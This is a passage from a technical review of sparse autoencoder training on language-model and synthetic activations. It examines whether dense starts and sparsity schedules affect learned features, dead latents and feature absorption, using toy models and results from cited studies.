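Starting dense does not protect the learned features if k later falls below the true L0. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* includes a run on a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, in which k falls slowly from 10 to 2 during training. While k is well above 5, some latents are wrong, mostly those for rare features. When k reaches 5, the SAE has learned the true features perfectly. As k falls further, latents begin to mix features, and those for common features start to break. An SAE that started from the correct solution also lost it at L0 = 1.8.

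So if the target L0 is too low, a schedule and fixed sparsity should both end in mixed dictionaries, provided that training converges. If training stops before it converges, the schedule could matter. A run that passes the correct L0 shortly before it stops might keep cleaner features than its final L0 would normally produce. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe would be a good place to look for this effect, because the penalty reaches full strength just as the learning rate reaches zero.

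Someone who wants clean features and short codes could instead train at the correct L0 and then keep only the strongest few activations. In the toy model, this should give much the same result as the SAE with an error of 4.88, which had the correct directions and a limit of five active latents. Despite its correct directions, that SAE had worse reconstructions than the one trained at L0 = 5, so it would rank lower on a plot of reconstruction error against L0, the usual way to compare types of SAE. On such a plot, a schedule could also look worse because it preserved the true features, or better because it mixed them more thoroughly.

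The same blog post reports a way to recover the features without ever training at the correct L0. It adds the reconstruction errors at two values of k, one too low and one too high:

loss = L₄ + w·L₈

where L₄ is the error with k = 4, L₈ the error with k = 8, and w a weight. With w = 1, the SAE had a separate latent for the common feature, but there was still clear mixing. With w = 20 it recovered all the features. The post suggests that the loss at k = 4 keeps the SAE away from the arbitrary solutions that k = 8 permits, while the loss at k = 8 removes the incentive to mix. A schedule from 8 to 4 uses the same two values but would be expected to fail, because by the end only the loss at k = 4 remains. In this toy model at least, training on both at once achieves something that training on one after the other can't.

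### How to find the correct L0

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE's decoder directions. They average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of directions. If two latents for unrelated features each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so more mixing should raise the average. In the toy model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five seeds.

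Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a known concept. The agreement between two quite different measures makes the estimate more credible. But for layer 5 of Gemma, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that similarity is better for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum.

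There may be no single correct L0. At L0 = 750 on Gemma, the latents seemed to fall into two groups, one cleaner than at L0 = 200 and one more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others, since BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. If so, a run that starts dense reaches the best L0 for different latents at different times, and some will already be losing their features while others are still improving.

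JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, behaved better at high L0. In the toy model, a wide range of penalty weights λ also gave an L0 close to the correct value of 11, so a ramp of λ may leave L0 near its correct value for much of the run. For their JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed most of Anthropic's January 2025 recipe but limited the ramp to the first 100 million of one billion tokens to keep the penalty constant for most of training.

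The transition test suggests a way to find L0 automatically, by starting too high and coming down. Every 100 steps, the algorithm changes L0 slightly and measures how the average similarity responds. It estimates the slope as

(new similarity − old similarity) / (change in L0)

and passes this to the Adam optimiser, which moves L0 in the direction that lowers the similarity. Because the curve is nearly flat just above the correct L0, the method also adjusts each estimate by a tenth of its size to favour lower values. (The printed formula makes the estimate more negative, which under ordinary gradient descent would favour higher values, so anyone who implements it should check the sign.)

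Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the search works very well in toy models but needs a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the learning rate for L0 and the limits on each change all have a large effect. The similarity is noisy and takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, so by the time a visible rise in similarity shows that L0 is too low, the SAE has already begun to mix features. The transition test shows that a long period at very low L0 does lasting harm, but not whether a brief dip from 200 to 180 would.

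### A dense solution that training did not leave

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, describes SAEs that never left an overly dense dictionary, although the explanation for the asymmetry implies that leaving one is easy.

Plascencia's synthetic data has 256 features in only 64 dimensions, so the features overlap, unlike those in the previous experiments. Their directions are random, and each input contains four to eight features on average, depending on how many features occur only alongside others. The SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty, with λ constant from the first step. Plascencia followed a protocol from the MAIS research agenda that fixed the data, optimiser and success criteria in advance. An SAE recovers the dictionary only if each of the 256 features has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

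None of the 200 SAEs trained under this protocol recovered the dictionary. They covered ten combinations of penalty weight, dictionary size and the degree to which some features occur only alongside others, with 20 seeds each. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more on all 165 combinations in the protocol, using small random batches instead of the full dataset at each step, and none of these did either. A third of them had only 128 latents and couldn't have succeeded, but even the best combination matched fewer than 5% of the features.

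The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, using codes that were 10 to 28 times too dense. In the combination whose 256-latent dictionaries aligned best under the protocol, about 115 latents were active on a typical input with six features. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to it.

The reconstruction error fell close to zero within a few thousand steps, because 128 latents along randomly chosen axes are already enough to reconstruct 64 dimensions perfectly. After that, only the penalty distinguished one dictionary from another. It fell extremely slowly, as the directions rotated and the same reconstructions needed less total activation.

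The rotation stopped far from the true features, and training for longer barely helped. When Plascencia doubled the number of steps from 200,000 to 400,000 for the best-aligned combination, the typical similarity rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. With small batches, the SAEs reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and stayed there for the remaining 140,000.

A stronger penalty did not help either. With half of the feature pairs nested, raising λ from 0.0003 to 0.01 increased the average number of active latents from about 75 to 122 out of 256. The sum of the activations can fall even when more latents are active, if they activate more weakly. Ramping up λ therefore may not always take an SAE from dense codes to sparse ones.

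Plascencia tested no schedules, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. It is still relevant to the case for a dense start, because its SAEs started dense without a ramp, with about half of their latents active at the first step. They quickly found a dense solution and stayed close to it. A ramp from λ = 0 would prolong this first phase, and it's hard to see why that would help.

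The two sets of results are compatible because the SAEs in the transition test were forced to become sparse. BatchTopK lowered their quota to 11 active latents, so any dictionary that needed 20 stopped working. An L1 penalty raises the loss for dense codes but still allows them. The data also differ, since only Plascencia's features overlap. To separate these explanations, someone could train BatchTopK SAEs on Plascencia's data, some with L0 fixed at 8 and others with L0 lowered from 100 to 8. This would take little compute, as Plascencia trained 20 SAEs with small batches in under ten minutes. If the dense start did worse, that would be the first good evidence that a dense phase can damage the final dictionary.

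### What is known from real activations

No published study appears to have repeated the transition test on a language model. A few results bear on it indirectly.

SAEs trained on real language model activations, like those trained on synthetic data, can reach good reconstruction before their features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on budgets from five million tokens up to a reference run of 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match at five million tokens and 29% at 50 million. They conclude that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations without having learned reproducible features. A short test of sparsity schedules could therefore show equal reconstruction long before the dictionaries had settled enough to compare.

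*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how far the decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE had moved from their random starting values. At both 5% and 10% of training, most had hardly moved, although reconstruction had already levelled off. Many recipes complete their ramp in this period. If the directions barely change while the SAE is dense, a short ramp can have little effect on the dictionary through them, though it could still affect which latents stay in use. The ramp in the transition test took up five sixths of training, so the test's results may apply more to long schedules than to these short ones.

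The closest to a direct comparison is an ablation in *SoftSAE* (2026), which introduces an SAE that chooses the number of active latents for each input. During training, the method lowers the target k and gradually sharpens the selection of latents. On activations from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, training without this annealing made reconstruction slightly but consistently worse across settings. The ablation didn't measure the features, and better reconstruction can go with worse features, as the errors of 2.73 and 4.88 in the toy model showed.

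One report describes a benefit to the features themselves, on a synthetic benchmark. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how an AI agent searched for better training methods on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic dataset with about 16,000 known features. The agent found that starting with a higher k and lowering it linearly "seems to help". This was one of several changes that together raised the average match between latents and true directions from 0.78 to 0.84, and the post gives no separate figure for it. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so they could not have represented every feature even with the correct L0. A dense start could conceivably help in that situation even though it does nothing in a toy model with a latent for every feature.

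According to the post, some of the gains probably come from tuning to this one dataset. Its checks on language models had been inconclusive because the benchmark scores were noisy and often conflicted. Evaluating one change properly, with several seeds and L0 values, could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute.

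## Does a dense start prevent dead latents?

Makhzani and Frey lowered k gradually because they expected a low k at the start to leave some units untrained. A dense start gives more latents a gradient early in training, but they can still die once k falls. The evidence that a dense start reduces the final number of dead latents is indirect, because researchers who count them have mostly either kept k fixed or lowered it in every run.

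### How TopK leaves latents without a gradient

A latent that TopK never selects gets no gradient, so its weights never change. Meanwhile, training often raises the scores of the selected latents, which makes them harder to displace.

Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, at right angles to one another and equally common. Each input contains exactly one of them, with strength 1. An SAE has four latents, and each latent's decoder direction starts out equal to its encoder weights. Both can change in length. The starting scores are:

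| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1, TopK selects latent 1 on A and B, and latent 2 on C and D. Training raises their scores on those inputs from 0.5 to 0.71. Latent 1 then reconstructs both A and B as half A and half B, and latent 2 does the same with C and D. The squared error is ½ on every input, although four latents could represent four features perfectly. Latents 3 and 4 never change. (As in the earlier example with two latents, this deadlock depends on A and B being equally common.)

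At k = 3, input B activates latents 1, 3 and 4 together. Latents 3 and 4 now get a gradient, and they grow because they reduce the error that latent 1 leaves on B. Latent 1 turns towards A. If training continues until the reconstruction is perfect, the scores on B are roughly as follows:

| Score on input B | Latent 1 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After training at k = 1 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
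| After training at k = 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

When k falls to 1, TopK selects latent 3 on B and latent 1 only on A. The dense phase has kept latent 3 from dying and allowed the SAE to reconstruct A and B perfectly.

Latent 4 still dies. Its initial weights were half the size of latent 3's, and it learned from the same errors on the same input. Under plain gradient descent, its score on B is therefore always exactly half of latent 3's, and a longer dense phase would make no difference. Latent 4 could have been useful on C or D, where latent 2 still mixes two features, but it was never active there.

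A dense phase trains latents on the inputs that already activate them, and several latents may learn to represent the same feature together. Once k falls, the top k may include only one of them.

### How an L1 penalty turns latents off

Under an L1 penalty, latents don't compete for a fixed number of places, but the penalty can still turn one off permanently. Let r be the reconstruction error x − x̂ and d the latent's decoder direction. On an input where the latent is active, gradient descent raises its activation if

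2(r · d) > λ

and lowers it otherwise. Early in training d is nearly random, so r · d is often small or negative, and the penalty pushes down even latents that could have become useful. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe where this can end. Once a latent's score is below zero on all the data, ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so the latent's own weights stop changing.

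A ramp that starts at λ = 0 postpones this push. Once λ reaches its final value, the same inequality applies, and a latent that fails it on every input will shrink until it turns off. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the strongest penalty they tried, about 80% of the latents died during training, even though none were dead at the start.

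### Remedies that don't need a schedule

There are other ways to keep latents alive, and a schedule has to be judged by what it adds to them.

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. In the example with four latents, C and D are such inputs, so resampling could point latent 4 at C. Latent 4 would then take over C if its new score were above latent 2's 0.71. The dense phase couldn't do this because it left latent 4 pointing at B.

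An auxiliary loss gives dead latents a gradient without letting them into the main reconstruction. Gao and colleagues take the error e = x − x̂ that the active latents leave, and train the highest-scoring dead latents to reproduce it. If ê is their attempt, the total loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually set to 1/32. In the example at k = 1, the error on B is half of B minus half of A. Latents 3 and 4 learn to reproduce it until latent 3's score passes 0.71, and latent 3 then takes over B. Latent 4 stays dead, since it scores lower than latent 3 on B and zero everywhere else. The auxiliary loss therefore saves the same latent as the dense start did, with k at its final value throughout.

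The last remedy is to initialise the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it adds to the reconstruction. When the SAE has reconstructed little of an input, r is close to x, so r · d is close to the latent's score and therefore positive. The first updates then strengthen the latent. If the encoder and decoder directions were unrelated, r · d would be negative about half the time. The example already used this initialisation and still lost latents, so it isn't enough by itself.

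In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without any mitigation. With the auxiliary loss and the transposed encoder, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. That is still more than a million dead latents, which leaves room for a schedule to help. A schedule could also shorten the time that latents spend dead, or make the auxiliary loss unnecessary.

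Limited evidence suggests that k-annealing can replace the auxiliary loss. Starting k at 4,096 on Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues had little trouble with dead latents even without that loss. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the same model with a fixed k and no auxiliary loss, and between 80% and 88% of the latents died. Their SAEs had 131,072 latents, the larger of the two sizes that He and colleagues used. The two teams used different training recipes, so we can't attribute this large gap to the schedule. Repeating the fixed-k runs with k starting at 4,096 would be a good test.

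### Does a low k cause the deaths?

The case for a dense start assumes that latents die because k is low. Two studies with fixed k partly support this.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of scientific papers. They used values of k from 16 to 128, an auxiliary loss, and encoder directions parallel to the decoder's. Dead latents appeared only at k = 16, and all of them had revived by the end of training. A sparsity schedule could have prevented these temporary deaths, but it couldn't have lowered the final number of dead latents.

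Recovery was less complete when MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. They used an auxiliary loss, dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents and k from 16 to 256. Dead latents took longer to revive at lower k, especially in large dictionaries, and in some of the sparsest SAEs, some never revived. A dense start seems most promising in a case like this. One could train at k = 256 until nearly all latents are alive and then lower k to 16, but MacMillan and Ouellette didn't try this, and the revived latents might die again.

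The results of Chaudhry and colleagues don't fit the assumption so well. Their TopK SAEs had no auxiliary loss, and the share of dead latents didn't consistently fall as k rose:

| Model | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 2.3% | 13.9% | not reported | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 131,072 latents | not reported | 88.0% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

On Pythia, far fewer latents died at k = 16 than at k = 32. On Llama, about 80% died even when k was 128 throughout, so starting at 128 and lowering k to 32 would probably not prevent many of these deaths. The much higher starting k that He and colleagues used could still have a different effect.

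### Latents that die as k falls

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) give the most detailed record of latents dying during a schedule. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to an image autoencoder and trained it on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room). They held k at 500 for the first 15 epochs, lowered it to 50 over the next 40, and kept it at 50 for the last five.

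| Dead latents | k = 500 | k = 50 | After 100 more epochs at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Shapes3D | 4.8% | 62.7% | 59.8% |

Nearly all the latents were in use at the end of the dense phase, but many of them later died. A dense start is therefore not enough to prevent dead latents, at least in this setup. Further training changed little, so the deaths were not just a brief reaction to the drop in k.

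Roy and colleagues conclude that the collapse is intrinsic to sparsification. However, they lowered k in the same way in all their TopK runs and report none with k fixed at 50. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the schedule saved some latents, killed some or made no difference.

Roy and colleagues also define dead latents more broadly than usual, counting any latent that is active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, even if it still activates occasionally and continues to learn. The average latent is active on 6.1% of inputs at k = 500 but on only 0.6% at k = 50, so lowering k brings latents closer to the cutoff even if none of them stops working. The broad definition probably explains only a small part of the result, because when they halved the cutoff to 0.05% after the extra training, the dead share fell by less than one percentage point on either dataset.

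The SAEs had some protection against dead latents. Their encoder weights were the transpose of the decoder's, and the training procedure adjusted the biases of inactive latents. It also reinitialised latents that had been inactive for more than five epochs, but only when over half of all latents were dead. This rule probably never applied on dSprites, where 34.4% of latents were dead. Roy and colleagues don't mention an auxiliary loss, which might have kept many more latents active.

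They also tried an L1 penalty and raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 epochs. This left 41.7% of latents dead on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D. These SAEs ended with roughly 33 to 41 active latents per input instead of 50, so the comparison with TopK is not at equal sparsity. On Shapes3D, about 90% of latents were dead from the start of the ramp, so the later increase in λ can't have killed them.

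Simon and colleagues also warn that lowering k can kill latents in a TopK SAE that starts with none dead. They mention this in one sentence without figures, but Roy and colleagues' results are consistent with it.

### When the activations have a large offset

Some latents are dead before training begins because of the activations the SAE is trained on. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on several models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced the difference to dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every input.

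Suppose one input dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. If a latent's encoder weight on that dimension is −0.01, the dimension contributes −10 on every input, which the others can rarely outweigh, so the latent is almost never active. With a weight of +0.01, the contribution is +10 and the latent is almost always active. Under TopK, the latents that best match the constant part fill the k places on every input, and many others with positive pre-activations are never selected.

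Simon and colleagues measure the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. For an SAE with n latents and random weights, they estimate the share that is never active as

- Φ(−C/γ) if only ReLU turns latents off
- Φ(t − C/γ) under TopK, when γ is large

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and t is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability k/n. The ReLU formula doesn't contain k. At γ = 5 with 8,192 latents, the TopK formula gives:

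| Starting k | Dead before training |
|---|---|
| 64 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 62% |
| 4,096 | 20% |

A higher starting k therefore brings many latents back into use, but at least 20% stay dead because their scores are negative on every input.

A dense start also mainly helps the latents most likely to recover without it. Using synthetic data and a fixed k, Simon and colleagues tracked latents that were dead only because others outscored them and latents that had negative scores on every input. At γ = 20, the outscored latents came back into the top k within about 200,000 steps. The always-active latents first learned the offset and then weakened, which made room for others but also pushed some active latents below zero. The latents with negative scores on every input recovered much more slowly. They have no gradient of their own, so they revive only as the decoder bias, which the SAE subtracts from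 every input, gradually learns the offset. When γ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

The auxiliary loss doesn't revive latents with negative scores either, because it also applies ReLU. Setting the decoder bias to the centre of the activations before training works better. This reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, another protein model. It also improved the features on ESM3, where an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred start had latents for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as large.

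Centring doesn't always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, a model of DNA, four directions contain 99% of the activation variance. Latents that don't match these directions rarely reach the top k, and 73% were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the activations so that all directions have equal variance eliminated these deaths.

The offset may not be much of an obstacle for ordinary language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But when an SAE starts from uncentred activations, a comparison of schedules may mostly measure how well each one handles the offset, which centring would remove with almost no extra computation.

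### When dictionary directions are too similar

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to coherence, the similarity among many dictionary directions. With an L1 penalty and very similar directions, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best code. They argue that an SAE's encoder is too simple to reproduce these large changes, so training pushes the scores of the affected latents below zero.

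One test used synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active on each input. Each direction combines a random part of its own with a part they all share. With no shared part, few latents died. When the shared part was large enough to give pairs of directions a cosine similarity of about 0.9, TopK lost 97.7% of its latents at k = 16 and 96.5% at k = 32. The method that Chaudhry and colleagues propose lost about 41% at similar sparsity.

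However, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of an offset. The strengths are all positive, so the shared part adds up to a large constant in every input. The published settings give a γ of about 9, for which the formula of Simon and colleagues predicts that about 95% of latents are dead before training at k = 16, and about 91% at k = 32. The offset alone could therefore explain most of the dead latents in the TopK SAEs. Training the same SAEs on centred data would show how many latents are still dead without the offset.

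The proposed method also includes a schedule. It adds a penalty on squared activations, which makes the codes more stable, and gives each latent its own L1 weight w. Latents with low average activation get higher weights, up to ten times the base penalty in the Llama runs. A useful latent that happened to start out inactive would quickly reach the maximum weight and might never recover. To prevent this, all weights stay at 1 for a warm-up period and then move gradually to their individual values:

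effective weight = 1 + ρ(w − 1)

where ρ rises from 0 to 1. This delayed ramp has the same purpose as a dense start, which is to let latents learn something before the pressure on them increases. But it changes how the penalty is divided among latents, and the base penalty is there from the first step.

The comparison with TopK doesn't show how much the ramp contributes, because the two methods also differ in their activation function and penalty. The proposed method also didn't always have fewer dead latents. On Pythia with about 16 active latents, 6.6% of its latents died, compared with 2.3% for TopK. On Llama with a target of 32 active latents, it reduced the share of dead latents from 88% to 55%, but it explained only 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for TopK.

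### Warm-up in variational autoencoders

Researchers have tested a similar idea in variational autoencoders, which represent each input by a probability distribution over a set of hidden units. The loss includes a penalty on each unit whose distribution differs from a fixed default. This penalty is zero for a unit that carries no information, so training can turn units off before the decoder has learned to use them. In *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Sønderby and colleagues reported that more units stayed in use if the weight of the penalty rose gradually from zero to its normal value at the start of training.

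The warm-up doesn't change the final objective, so here the course of training affects how many units end up in use. It is more like a ramp of λ than k-annealing, because the regulariser is a penalty and doesn't limit the number of active units. An unused unit in a variational autoencoder can still receive some gradient, whereas TopK and ReLU pass none to an inactive latent. Early deaths may therefore be harder to reverse in an SAE, which makes a lasting benefit from a ramp more plausible there too. But p-annealed SAEs have many dead latents despite a long penalty warm-up, which is a reason for caution.

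## Does a dense start prevent feature absorption?

Dead latents are easy to find because they never activate, but absorption is harder to notice because the affected latent still activates on most of the right inputs. A simple model suggests that a dense start can delay absorption but can't prevent it.

### Absorption in first-letter tasks

Chanin and colleagues looked for gaps using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a token. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Each prompt listed a few tokens with their first letters, followed by a new token. The researchers recorded the activation at the new token and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the data. On the other 20%, they compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar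 to that probe. No SAE did as well as the probes.

One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. To check whether the language model used this contribution, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from that latent beforehand.

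The *absorption rate* counts cases like this one. For each letter, the researchers identify the main latent, or several if the letter has split, for example into upper and lower case. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. A token counts as absorbed if removing one particular latent has a much larger effect than removing any other, and if that latent's direction partly matches the probe's. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The measure is conservative because it leaves out tokens on which the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the missing direction.

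Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained themselves. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the letter latents then begin to activate on tokens that start with other letters. The best L0 also varied by letter, from the lowest values for rare letters such as Z to around 30 to 50 for others. The researchers conclude that no choice of size or sparsity is enough to solve the problem.

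In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an L0 of 120. Using a similar first-letter measure, they found full absorption, where all the main latents are essentially off, in 21.4% of cases.

These comparisons vary the final sparsity but not the schedule used to reach it. In SAEBench, the ReLU SAEs had a brief penalty warm-up but still did worse on absorption than the Gated SAEs. This is some indirect evidence that a brief dense start is unlikely to prevent absorption.

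### Why an L1 penalty leads to absorption

Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child feature, such as "short". They are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the inputs to consider are p and p + c. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction. On p + c, both latents activate at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

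Now tilt the child latent's direction towards the parent by an angle θ:

d = cos θ · c + sin θ · p

To supply the whole of c, the child latent needs an activation of 1/cos θ. It then also supplies tan θ of the parent direction, which leaves only 1 − tan θ for the parent latent. The L1 cost on a child input is therefore

1/cos θ + 1 − tan θ

| Tilt θ | Child latent | Parent latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
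| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 15° | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction is perfect at every angle in the table, and inputs with only the parent always have a sparsity penalty of 1. At 45° the parent latent is off whenever the child is present, so absorption is complete.

An ordinary SAE encoder can produce all these codes. If the parent latent has encoder weights p − tan θ · c, its score is 1 on p and 1 − tan θ on p + c. If the child latent has weights c/cos θ, its score is 0 on p and 1/cos θ on p + c. The encoder needs no biases, and its weights change smoothly as θ grows.

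The slope of the cost is −1/(1 + sin θ), which is negative from 0° to 45°. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and no barrier keeps training from leaving it. If the loss is squared error plus λ times the L1 cost, shrinkage changes the slope of the loss at θ = 0 from −λ to −λ(1 − λ/2), which is still negative for any λ between 0 and 2.

For these two inputs, we can also prove that the absorbed dictionary is optimal. When directions have length one and activations are not negative, the sum of the activations is at least the length of the reconstruction. Exact reconstruction therefore requires activations that sum to at least 1 on p and √2 on p + c, the lengths of the two inputs. The absorbed dictionary reaches both minimums. It remains optimal if we allow imperfect reconstruction, because a latent that points straight at an input gives the best possible trade-off between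 error and activation. This is true for any positive λ and however common the child is. At λ = 0, all the tilts in the table have the same loss, so no penalty strength gives the correct dictionary a lower loss than the absorbed one.

A dense start could produce the correct dictionary before the final phase of training, but the final phase would then move away from it. In the one-variable example of path dependence, by contrast, the loss had two minima, and the path determined which one training reached.

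Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a child latent whose direction may grow longer than one, where the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1. Their proof shows that the loss falls along one path, but doesn't show that the path ends at the best dictionary overall. The two-input proof above doesn't extend easily to many features, because the code with the lowest penalty would then use a separate latent for every combination of features, which is more latents than any realistic dictionary has. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (September 2026) lists the general case as an open problem, asking when an L1 penalty recovers the true directions of features that tend to occur together and when it merges them.

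### A penalty ramp postpones the tilt

We can estimate how long a ramp delays absorption. Suppose the encoder keeps up with the decoder and training uses plain gradient descent. The tilt then grows at a rate proportional to

λ × (frequency of the child) / (1 + sin θ)

The tilt at a given step therefore depends on the sum of λ over all steps so far. Over a linear ramp of T steps, λ adds up to half of what it would over T steps at full strength, so if absorption takes longer than the ramp, it finishes T/2 steps later than with a constant λ. For a 10,000-step warm-up in a 200,000-step run, the delay is 5,000 steps.

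A ramp over the whole run has a larger effect. An L1 penalty that followed Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, including its learning-rate decay, would apply about 45% of the total pressure of a constant λ. Common child features would still be fully absorbed before the end of the run. Very rare ones would escape full absorption with or without the ramp, though they would tilt less with it. The ramp would prevent full absorption by the end of the run only for features in between, whose frequencies span a factor of about 2.2. This difference would disappear if training continued at the final λ.

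The Adam optimiser would probably shorten the delay. It takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, so once the reconstruction error is low, a weak penalty early in the ramp could move the child latent faster than it would under plain gradient descent.

The pull away from the correct dictionary also depends on the shape of the penalty. At p = 0.2, it starts out only a fifth as strong as under L1 with the same λ, which may partly explain why p-annealed SAEs did well on absorption. The penalty still falls all the way to 45°, so the correct dictionary isn't stable at p = 0.2 either.

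### Under TopK, the pressure depends on k

TopK has no sparsity penalty. With k = 2, both latents can be active on p + c, and every tilt from 0° to 45° gives zero error, so the loss does not push the SAE towards either absorption or the correct dictionary.

With k = 1, the correct dictionary can reconstruct only one of the two features in p + c, which leaves a squared error of 1. If TopK keeps the child latent on these inputs, training rotates that latent towards the parent direction. After a rotation of θ, the error is 1 − sin 2θ, which falls to zero at 45°. If TopK keeps the parent latent instead, the child latent dies because the child feature never occurs alone, and the parent latent becomes a mixture of the two features.

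Lowering k from 2 to 1 therefore postpones the pressure until k falls below the number of features present. After that, the loss is the same as if k had been 1 from the beginning, and the correct dictionary is no more stable. If the final k were high enough for all the features, this pressure would never appear, with or without a schedule. SAEs trained on language models probably don't usually meet that condition, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think L0 is too low in most public SAEs.

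A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues fits this account. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. This gives an average of

0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14

features per input, slightly more than the quota. Absorption saves one active latent whenever the child is present, which lowers the average to 1.90. The SAE could therefore reconstruct its inputs perfectly with absorption but not without it, and it did learn an absorbed dictionary. Training it with k = 3 would be a useful check, because the pressure should then be gone.

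JumpReLU's original sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, so nothing pushes the directions towards absorption while reconstruction is perfect. But the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU and have plenty of absorption, so this doesn't seem to prevent much of it in practice.

### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

The tilt model has only two features, whose strengths are equal and constant, and the child never occurs without the parent. It also assumes that the encoder can produce the right codes. Chanin and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in their main toy experiments, which used four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other features on 5%.

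When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the child feature appeared only with the parent feature, the child latent absorbed the parent's direction, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The presence of other features is therefore not enough to prevent absorption.

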